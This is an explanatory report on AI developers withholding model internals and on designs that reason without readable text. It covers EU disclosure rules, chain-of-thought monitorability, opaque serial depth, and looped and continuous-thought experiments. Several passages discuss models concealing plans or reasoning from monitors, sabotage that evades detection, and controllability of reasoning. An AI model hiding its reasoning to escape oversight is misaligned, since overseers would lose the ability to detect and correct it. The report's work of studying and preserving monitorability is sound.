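# Effects of reduced disclosure of AI model internals on capability and external oversight

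## What developers can withhold, and from whom

The internals of an AI model are its architecture, the numbers it learned in training, the data, methods and computing power used to train it, and the reasoning text it writes before it replies. Developers of the strongest models publish less about these than they did a few years ago. Separately, some newer designs carry out part of their reasoning in a form that nobody, including the developer, can read. Both developments are forms of opacity, and they raise the questions of whether opacity makes models cheaper or better and how it affects external oversight, meaning the checks that users, outside evaluators, researchers and regulators can make.

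### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. It turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and reshapes the numbers. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again to get the next one.

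The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the layers that are set by training and stay fixed while the model answers. The activations are the intermediate numbers the layers compute as they process a text, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Nearly all leading models arrange their layers in a design called the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. Researchers call this working text the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why any sufficiently long run of step-by-step work has to pass through this text at some point, where a person or another program can look at it. In a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes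 it down as a token and reads it in again. Korbak and colleagues add that people won't necessarily understand the text, though models that learned from human writing tend to use words much as humans do.

### What a developer can keep back

Each item that a developer withholds deprives outsiders of different information. The architecture (the number, type and arrangement of layers) indicates how much a model can compute between one output token and the next. The parameter count helps outsiders estimate what the model costs to run. The composition of the training data bears on copyright, bias, and whether the model had already seen the questions in a test. Training compute roughly indicates the project's scale. A developer can also hide the token probabilities and return only the chosen tokens, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to a different answer. Developers can withhold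 the results of their own tests as well.

A model's weights are the most important thing a developer can withhold. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer, alter it, and inspect its activations. Evaluators call this white-box access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Some companies publish their models' weights but may still withhold the training data or the details of their training methods, because the weights can be used without either.

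Raw reasoning text is the newest item that developers can withhold. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that customers never see the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. They get a summary or, with one setting, no text at all. They also get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they cannot read but which their software passes back unchanged in later turns of the conversation. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only summaries. By contrast, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells firms that host its open-weight model gpt-oss how to return the raw text, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

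### The GPT-4 report

Developers had begun to disclose less before reasoning models arrived, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows. It describes a "Transformer-style" model that was trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then adjusted using feedback from human raters. It gives no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The report includes a graph of how well OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs, but the graph gives compute only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can check the forecast without learning how much compute GPT-4 used. In *The price of competition?* (2023), Kevin Klyman told The Stanford Daily that companies such as Google shared more information in the 2010s,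 and he attributed much of the shift to OpenAI. Klyman co-authored the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave ten companies an average score of 37 out of 100 in October 2023.

Competition was the more important of the two reasons for OpenAI's secrecy in March 2023, according to Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. He told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the company did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly, and spoke of safety mainly as a reason that would grow in importance as models became more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*).

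### Who sees what

A developer can withhold something from the public but share it with others. OpenAI planned to give further technical details of GPT-4 to "additional third parties", who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Contracts with outside evaluators may grant them no more access than a customer has, or may include access to raw traces and activations.

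The European Union has a written scheme for disclosure to regulators and business customers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to documenting each model, and the code's *Model Documentation Form* sorts every entry by recipient. The recipients are the AI Office (the EU body that supervises such models), national authorities, and "downstream providers", the firms that build products on others' models. The table compares some of the form's entries with what the public learned about GPT-4.

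| Item | Public (GPT-4, 2023) | Firms building on a model | National authorities | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | "Transformer-style" | General description | General description | General description |
| Parameter count | Nothing | A range | A range | Two significant figures |
| Training method | Two stages, in outline | Nothing | Main steps and design choices | Main steps and design choices |
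| Amount of training data | Nothing | Nothing | One significant figure | Two significant figures |
| Training compute | Nothing | Nothing | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |

The ranges are wide. The highest bracket for parameters is "more than one trillion", so a customer cannot tell from the form how far above one trillion a model is. Under the code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, downstream providers get their entries routinely, but the AI Office and the national authorities get theirs only when the AI Office requests them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only items strictly necessary to the AI Office's task or the national authorities'. All recipients must keep the information confidential. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing it, so a company can comply fully without making any of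 it public. The form has no entries for weights or raw reasoning text, although the AI Office may ask for additional information.

### Withholding and illegible computation

GPT-4's parameter count is a plain case of withholding. OpenAI knows the number and could end the secret in one sentence.

A model's computation can be illegible even to its developer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed the activations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network computed the rough size of the answer, a parallel path determined the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the result, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic had the weights, the activations and purpose-built tools, but it reports that its method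 captures only a fraction of the computation on short prompts, and that understanding the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort. If Anthropic had published the weights, outsiders would have faced the same difficulty.

A law can require a developer to disclose a number it has, but not an explanation that nobody has. The only options then are to do more research on reading activations or to choose a different design.

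Developers can withhold raw traces from customers because the traces are text that developers themselves can read. But designers can also build models whose reasoning is not text. Korbak and colleagues point to experimental models that reason in activations rather than in words and might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts. Such a model would leave no trace to disclose. Korbak and colleagues also suggest that withholding traces might keep reasoning legible. If users could see every chain of thought, developers would come under pressure to train it to look harmless, and it could then become a poorer guide to what the model is doing. The researchers make no recommendation on whether to show it.

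Researchers have begun to measure how much hidden computation a model can do. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. To calculate it, they break the model into simple operations with at most two inputs each and count the operations along the longest path from one readable point to the next. Operations that can run in parallel do not add to the count, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add both pairs and one to add their sums. The true depth is the smallest count that any reasonably sized breakdown could achieve. Nobody can search all the possible breakdowns, so the published figures are upper bounds.

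For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the bound is 4,490 steps in the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 in the version with 27 billion, so it rises far more slowly than the number of parameters. It also rises very little with the length of the text. In the smaller model the formula is 4370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, and doubling the text adds just eight steps. In a recurrent design, however, which carries activations forward from one token to the next, part of the depth grows in direct proportion to *T*, so the possible length of unwritten reasoning keeps increasing with the text.

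These counts depend on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permissive rule. Roughly, a written step is readable if the model first learned to produce that kind of output by imitating human-made material, and if the developer has neither added new symbols without a human meaning nor turned the old ones into a code for something else. Later training may still garble the text without changing the count, so the measure is only a proxy for legibility. A developer can calculate it before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the way it plans to run the model. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the figure. Outsiders who lack the architecture cannot calculate it, so a developer can withhold even the amount of a model's computation that is illegible.

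### How opacity could affect cost and quality

An answer depends on the model's weights, the prompt, the software and hardware that run the model, and chance in picking tokens. Publishing a description of the model changes none of these. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's parameter count in March 2023, the next answer would have read the same and cost the same to produce. Keeping a description secret therefore cannot by itself make a model cheaper to run or better, and any effect on capability, good or bad, must be indirect. Hiding raw traces behind summaries adds a little work, because something has to write the summary, though Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* describes the added delay as minimal.

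Illegible computation offers the most obvious capability gain, because it changes the model itself. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. A design that passes the activations on directly, or runs them through the same layers again, might get more reasoning out of the same number of parameters or the same length of text. Experiments are needed to establish whether it does and whether the gain outweighs the drawbacks. Any such gain would come from the design and would remain if the developer published the design in full.

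Secrecy can also protect a model against copying. A competitor who knows how a model was trained can repeat the process, and one with enough of the model's outputs can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Raw reasoning traces are especially useful for distillation because they show the model's working as well as its answers. If secrecy delays imitators, the developer keeps more of its revenue and has more reason to invest in the next model. It also faces less price competition, so customers may pay more for existing models.

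Customers also lose a way to check their bills. Developers commonly charge by the token, including reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, states that the company bills for these tokens even though they are not visible through its programming interface. Anthropic likewise charges for the full reasoning rather than the summary customers see, and warns them that the number of tokens on the bill will not match the number they see. Buyers can still compare total prices and results between suppliers, but they cannot count the hidden tokens or judge whether the model needed that many.

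Withholding methods has its slowest effect by reducing what researchers learn from one another. OpenAI could build GPT-4 as a transformer because other researchers had published the transformer six years earlier. When developers keep their methods to themselves, others must rediscover what works and repeat what failed, and researchers outside the companies cannot check the claims or improve on them. A developer that withholds a method may gain for a while even as the field advances more slowly, so one company's advantage would not show that secrecy makes AI models better in general.

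## The arguments for and against opacity

### Investment and copying

The commercial argument for withholding model internals is that secrecy delays imitators, which preserves a developer's incentive to invest and should eventually lead to better models. OpenAI gave a short version of this argument in the GPT-4 report.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) opposes secret or incomprehensible models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, but she concedes that too broad a rule against them could discourage companies from useful work.

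Rudin replies that a secret model can make money without being any better than an open one. Courts in the United States pay to license COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Researchers ran an open algorithm on records from Broward County, Florida, and got three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. According to Rudin, they were about as accurate as COMPAS.

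The COMPAS case shows that profits from secrecy are poor evidence of quality. It doesn't refute the commercial argument for keeping language model internals secret, because nobody can offer three free rules that do what GPT-4 does. But that argument only justifies withholding information from people who might use it to compete, which doesn't include an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

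A narrower version of the same argument is that developers who sell access to their models should hide raw traces to protect against copying, because the traces are especially useful for distillation. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) listed "competitive advantage" among the reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on the traces. He was "not at all happy" with the decision, because he would be paying for reasoning tokens while OpenAI hid key details of how the model had handled his prompt.

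Hiding reasoning traces protects a developer only if imitators can learn much less from the answers and summaries than from the traces, and researchers have begun to test this. To make up for hiding o1's reasoning, OpenAI said it would train the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer. This works against the protection, because rivals can collect those ideas from the answer.

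### Help to attackers

An attacker who knows how a system works can find its weak points sooner, so publishing the details makes an attack more likely to succeed. OpenAI alluded to this risk when it mentioned the "safety implications" of describing GPT-4. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic warned that malicious users might study the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had just begun to show customers, to design better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

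Computer security specialists have long argued over whether secrecy makes systems safer. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the standard argument against relying on secrecy back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the design. They grant that hiding a well-built system makes it harder to attack, but object to using secrecy as the main defence. Someone can still find a hidden flaw, and in the meantime the owners feel safer than they are and other designers don't learn from the mistake. Security researchers therefore usually report a flaw privately, give the developer time to fix it, and then publish it.

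Rudin also argues that if a credit score measures creditworthiness, publishing its formula does no harm, because people can raise their scores only by becoming more creditworthy. In her view, a score that people can game was probably badly designed.

Kerckhoffs' rule fits language models imperfectly. A cipher's secrecy depends on a short key that users can change if it is stolen, and a language model has no equivalent. Someone who obtains the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The argument that disclosure helps attackers is therefore strong for weights but weak for the parameter count or the amount of training compute, which are of very little use to a would-be jailbreaker. Raw reasoning traces fall somewhere between. In its first policy on them, Anthropic compromised by encrypting the rare passages that dealt with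 topics such as weapons or cyberattacks and letting customers read the rest.

### Pressure on the chain of thought

OpenAI's other reason for hiding o1's reasoning concerns safety. OpenAI argued roughly as follows:

1. If the chain of thought is legible and matches what the model is really doing, OpenAI can monitor it, for example for signs that the model is manipulating a user.
2. This works only if the model can write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI must not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or to please users.
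3. Reasoning without that training may contain things that OpenAI does not want users to see.
4. OpenAI should therefore keep the raw text to itself and show users a summary written by a model.

OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and said it had weighed several factors together, including competitive advantage and user experience. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the safety argument alone would have been enough.

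The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, took a similar position in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to avoid, other things being equal, training chains of thought to "look nice". For the same reason, it declines to recommend publishing them. The Forum wants developers to be able to put faithful reasoning first without outside pressure to "sanitize" it "for public consumption".

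Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could lead a company to give in to that pressure directly. Korbak and colleagues also describe a less obvious route, through the people who rate a model's answers during training. If these people can see the reasoning, it may affect their ratings, which developers use to build the reward model for the next round of training. The reasoning would then become more presentable without anyone intending it.

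In 2025, Anthropic showed that a company can resist the pressure to polish the reasoning it displays, at least for a time. It displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning, which it had left out of the training that gives Claude its usual personality, and told users to expect colder prose and some wrong or half-formed ideas. It also had a more speculative worry that a model might learn in training that others would read its thoughts and start to hide some of them. Anthropic called the display a research preview, and its customers now get summaries.

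The argument from pressure justifies hiding traces from the public but not from evaluators. A few people who have agreed to keep the text confidential cannot publish embarrassing screenshots, and their reading doesn't affect the ratings used in training. The argument also rests on the value of traces for catching misbehaviour, which is a reason to have more than one qualified reader. However, if a regulator fined companies for disturbing passages of reasoning, the companies would again have a motive to clean them up. Outside access would therefore work best if evaluators used traces to find out what a model does and whether its developer had trained on them, and imposed no penalty for disturbing passages.

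### Accuracy and interpretability

The main argument for illegible designs is efficiency. Activations carry far more information than written tokens, so a model that reasons in them might do more with the same resources. Korbak and colleagues warn about these architectures and cite two examples. Hao and colleagues (2024) worked on reasoning in a "continuous latent space", meaning in activations, and Geiping and colleagues (2025) worked on recurrent depth, in which the model runs data through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Korbak and colleagues also suggest studying hybrids, which would do some of their reasoning in activations and still write part of it down.

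The Frontier Model Forum does not dispute the possible gain, but it asks developers to count the loss of monitoring as a "significant con" of such architectures until tools for reading activations give as much insight as the text does. In one of its examples, a developer rejects a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The size of the gain therefore matters a great deal, and only experiments can measure it.

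The efficiency argument draws on an older, more general claim that accurate models have to be hard to understand. The best-known statement of this claim comes from the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), who compared decision trees with random forests, a method he had developed. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple questions that a person can follow from top to bottom. A random forest combines the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, each built with some randomness. Compared with a single tree, a forest reduced the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex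 prediction methods."

Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. On structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns, she finds that simple and complex methods often do equally well. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data, and its most accurate models ended up being simple. Rudin also objects to judging all decision trees by the 1984 program that Breiman used, which chose its questions by rules of thumb. Newer programs can search for the best small tree.

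She explains the missing trade-off with Breiman's own observation that many models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give four accounts of one event. Noise in the data makes the effect stronger. If chance largely determines whether a defendant is arrested again, no model can predict it well, and many models come close to the best achievable score. When there are that many good models, some are probably simple.

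Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that her argument is weaker when the data have little noise. She gives image recognition and language as examples, since there is no randomness in, for instance, whether a picture contains a chair. She accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate both fields. Language is perhaps a less clear case, since many different words can follow the same sentence. But her argument also requires that some class of simple models can closely approximate the complex ones, and nobody has found such a class for language.

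Rudin's evidence therefore refutes a universal trade-off, but it doesn't show that a fully interpretable language model could match GPT-4. Reading a chain of thought is also a much weaker form of interpretability than the one she defends, because her three rules are the entire model, while a chain of thought is a readable stage in an otherwise opaque process. The closest parallel in her work is an image classifier to which researchers added a layer that compares parts of a picture with examples from the training set, such as the head of a particular sparrow. The classifier stayed roughly as accurate, and people could see which comparisons had determined its answer.

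Written reasoning has so far come with higher accuracy. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition on its first attempt, against 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model not trained to reason at length. That result doesn't settle the efficiency argument, which compares written reasoning with unwritten reasoning. Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A developer of an illegible language model could provide the relevant comparison in a similar way, by reporting how a legible model with the same training budget performs.

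Breiman also argued that setting accuracy against interpretability is the wrong way to frame the question, because scientists want reliable information and an accurate black box may supply more of it. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, his random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. He then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much worse the forest became. This identified two variables that logistic regression had missed, either of which carried nearly all the predictive power. His argument works well for medical research, where the model is a tool for learning about patients, but someone overseeing an AI system needs to know about the model itself, including how it would behave on untested inputs.

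### The claim that readable reasoning is fragile

A more sceptical argument for illegible designs is that developers would give up very little by adopting them. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models very often base decisions on factors they never mention in their reasoning, and that monitoring the reasoning therefore couldn't support strong claims about safety. The reasoning may also become less useful. Korbak and colleagues expect that heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results however it reaches them, could make the reasoning less like ordinary English. Penalties for length could make a model skip steps, and more capable models might learn to conceal their plans. If readable reasoning is already incomplete and likely to get worse, a developer might as well choose the more efficient design.

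Korbak and colleagues accept these premises but reject the conclusion. They distinguish between reasoning that a model tends to write down but doesn't need to, a tendency training could easily change, and reasoning that it has to write down because the task is too long for a single pass through its layers. They think many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that has to avoid detection, would probably require the second kind, though they call this an open question. Even an incomplete record can reveal some misbehaviour. A design that never writes its reasoning down removes that record entirely, whereas training a transformer only might ruin it.

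There is also evidence that current models are bad at concealment. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* examines CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning. OpenAI considers the models' poor control reassuring, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request will probably find it hard to disguise that reasoning from a monitor. Models' control could improve with training, however, and as they learn to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

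### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The simplest argument against withholding model internals is that it forces buyers, regulators and the public to take developers at their word, because outsiders can check some claims about a model only by examining its internals. Hall and colleagues make this argument on behalf of customers, who need assurance that an AI product does what its seller promises, and of people whose medical care or bail depends on a model.

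Secrecy can also lead outsiders to wrong conclusions that may harm the owner. The news organisation ProPublica couldn't see how COMPAS worked, so it built a simple statistical model that imitated the tool's scores and concluded from the imitation that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this may be a mistake. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation can use race even if the original does not. If the owner had published the formula, anyone could have checked whether it used race.

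The best reply is that people can check a lot by watching what a model does. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good while other models showed it was dangerous. Residents could tell something was wrong without seeing the formula, because there was ash on their cars, but they couldn't find out why it had happened or whether it would happen again. Watching a model's behaviour is even less useful for checking claims about how a developer trained it, such as a promise not to train on its chain of thought.

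### Late errors and self-assessment

Errors may also last longer when fewer people can look for them. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a COMPAS form, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. With 130 entries and independent mistakes, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A defendant who doesn't know the formula cannot recalculate the score to show that a typing error changed it.

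AI developers have missed errors in their own training. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function, the program that scores a model's attempts during training. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it was at least the second independent accident of this kind. OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum hoped to prevent such damage by keeping chains of thought from the public, but in this case an error inside the company caused it.

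Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the error. If 8% of inputs are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier accident affected fewer than 0.01% of the samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood Research admits that it is guessing about what went wrong inside Anthropic, and it praises the company for reporting the errors at all.

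That praise complicates both sides' arguments. Outsiders could criticise Anthropic only because it had disclosed the error. They couldn't have found it earlier without access to training records, which no developer is likely to publish in full. More access also doesn't guarantee more scrutiny. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who notes that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix what they find. A few evaluators with time, skill and access to the right records would probably catch more than a large public without them.

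A related complaint is that a company that profits from releasing a model also chooses its safety tests, runs them and interprets the results. Rudin compares sellers of secret models to the credit rating agencies that helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis, because in both cases the firm that profited didn't suffer the consequences of a bad judgement. The developers' best answer is that they know their models better than anyone and can let others verify the results in confidence. The European Union's code of practice partly provides for this. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), signatories must send the AI Office five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A regulator can use these samples to check how the company scored its tests, but not to examine reasoning that the model never wrote down.

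### A race to give up readability

The last argument is about competition between developers. Even if all of them would like to keep reasoning readable, each may give it up for fear that a competitor will do so first. In September 2026, during a dispute about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

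A simple game with two firms and invented payoffs shows when such a race would occur. Each firm chooses a readable or an unreadable design, and each earns 10 if both choose readable ones. A firm that switches to an unreadable design alone takes 4 from its competitor, because its model is better or cheaper. Every switch also costs each firm 3, because accidents become harder to prevent and hurt the whole industry.

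| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays readable** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 11 |
| **A switches** | A earns 11, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A earns more by switching whether B stays readable (11 rather than 10) or switches too (4 rather than 3). The same is true for B, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms switch and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had stayed readable.

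The result depends on the assumption that a firm gains more from the customers it takes by switching (4) than it loses through its own share of the harm (3). If a lone switcher could take only 2, it would earn 9, less than the 10 it gets by staying. A firm whose competitor had switched would earn 5 by staying and 4 by following, so neither firm would switch. In general, there is a dilemma when *g* > *h* > 0, where *g* is what a lone switcher takes and *h* is the harm that each switch does to each firm. A fine of more than 1 for switching would also end the dilemma in the table.

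The table also assumes that an unreadable design only moves customers from one firm to the other. If it also raised the value of each firm's product by more than 6, both firms would be better off after switching and would face no dilemma. The switch might still harm people outside the two firms, which the table leaves out. Both *g* and this extra value depend on how much capability an unreadable design adds.

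Pachocki blamed "confused reporting" for the danger of a race. In the table, rumours make no difference, because each firm does better by switching whatever the other does. But they could matter if a lone switcher gained only 2 while its competitor still lost 4, perhaps because some customers left the market. The lone switcher would then earn 9 and its competitor 3. Each firm would do best by copying the other, so its choice would depend on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will switch with probability *p*, it expects 10 − 7*p* from staying and 9 − 5*p* from switching, so it should stay if *p* is below one half. A false report that pushed *p* above one half could start a race that neither firm wanted.

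Firms in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty or a binding agreement, while firms that only want to match each other may need only reliable information. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues mostly requested information. The group of about forty researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability and to publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They also asked developers to weigh those results alongside capability and other safety tests when deciding whether to train or release a model.

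Their examples leave developers much freedom. A developer might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and explain its decision in the system card if it releases the model. If the reasoning becomes less monitorable during training, the developer might return to an earlier saved version. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in the model's behaviour, because a promise to preserve readable reasoning at any cost could rule out better safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum repeated the request for published results in 2026, but asked developers to report them only "as appropriate". If a company leaves out a bad result under that wording, its competitors can't tell whether it has switched to an architecture that nobody can monitor.

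## Experiments on reasoning that is never written down

A developer has a reason to give up readable reasoning only if doing so makes its model cheaper or better. Researchers have tested two designs that can do some reasoning without writing it down. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token, and a model with continuous thoughts feeds its activations back in as input instead of writing tokens. Both designs can save resources, mainly memory or written text. But in the closest like-for-like comparison of general language models, looped models needed more computing power than standard ones to predict text equally well.

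### How the designs work

In a standard transformer, every layer has its own weights, and data pass through each layer once per token. The model also saves some activations from earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. But each layer can look up only what the same layer saved, so the cache cannot carry a late layer's result back to an early layer. Only the chain of thought can do that, which is why Korbak and colleagues describe it as the model's working memory.

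Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped transformer that can compute for longer before each token:

1. A few ordinary layers, the prelude, turn the text into activations.
2. The model fills a working state with random numbers.
3. A block of layers combines the working state with the prelude's output to produce a new working state.
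4. The same block, with the same weights, repeats this as many times as the user chooses.
5. A few final layers, the coda, turn the last working state into probabilities for the next token.

The prelude's output goes into every loop to keep the repeated calculation stable. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so the finished model can run with few loops or many.

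*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that lets a model reason without writing tokens. At each step, a standard model reduces the activations from its last layer to a single token. After reading the question, a Coconut model instead feeds those activations straight back into the first layer as the next input. It does this a fixed number of times, then switches back to text. Unlike a looped transformer, which still writes a token after each set of loops, a Coconut model may write nothing until its answer.

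### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a standard model has 40 layers, and a looped model has 8 layers that run once and a block of 8 more that runs four times. The looped model makes 8 + 8 × 4 = 40 layer passes per token, the same as the standard model, but stores the weights of only 16 layers. If the block runs eight times instead, the looped model makes 8 + 8 × 8 = 72 passes, 1.8 times as many as the standard model.

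Looping therefore reduces the number of weights and the memory needed to hold them, but each pass through a layer takes just as much computation. It can reduce total computation only if the model writes less text. If the standard model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it makes 40,000 layer passes. If the model with eight loops needs only 300 tokens, it makes 21,600, or 46% fewer. The looped model breaks even at about 555 tokens, so it has to write over 44% less text to save any computation.

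| Design | Layers stored | Reasoning steps | Layer passes per step | Total layer passes | Longest run without text, in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 1,000 tokens | 40 | 40,000 | 40 |
| Four loops | 16 | 1,000 tokens | 40 | 40,000 | 40 |
| Eight loops | 16 | 300 tokens | 72 | 21,600 | 72 |
| Continuous thoughts | 40 | 300 thoughts | 40 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

The last column is a rough version of opaque serial depth, which counts simple operations rather than layers. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation for a standard transformer:

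depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of activations per token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 4,096 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. The depth is then 3,280 for the 40-layer model, 5,904 for the model with eight loops, and 984,000 for the model with 300 continuous thoughts. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought and a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown so slowly in such models that they equate doubling it through looping with years of ordinary growth.

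Depth matters because some problems seem to need many steps in sequence, however much work a computer can do in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one standard form of planning is among these problems if some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true. It should therefore be hard for a model with low opaque serial depth to do much planning without writing any of it down.

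A minor engineering choice, sharing cache entries between loops, can greatly increase a looped model's opaque serial depth. A looped model normally saves separate cache entries for every loop, so its cache grows with the number of loops even though its weights don't. Geiping and colleagues shrank the cache by letting different loops share entries, which did not lower their model's score on a conversation test. But an early loop on a new token can then read what a late loop saved for the previous token, so late results get back to early loops without passing through text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that such a model's opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

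Measured depth also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds, passing both activations and text from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound on its depth of 608,016 if those intermediate states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. Research on reading activations could therefore lower the bound about 26-fold without any change to the model.

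### Results with continuous thoughts

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They first trained the model on problems with written solutions. In each later stage, they replaced the first remaining written step of each solution with continuous thoughts, using one for logic problems and two for mathematics. By the last stage, the model reasoned only in continuous thoughts.

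The researchers used three sets of problems. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, and ProntoQA contains simple logic puzzles. ProsQA, which they created, requires the model to find a route through a network of statements such as "every A is a B". The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. The token counts include continuous thoughts but not pause tokens, which are fixed symbols that give a model extra computation without carrying a result forward.

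| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
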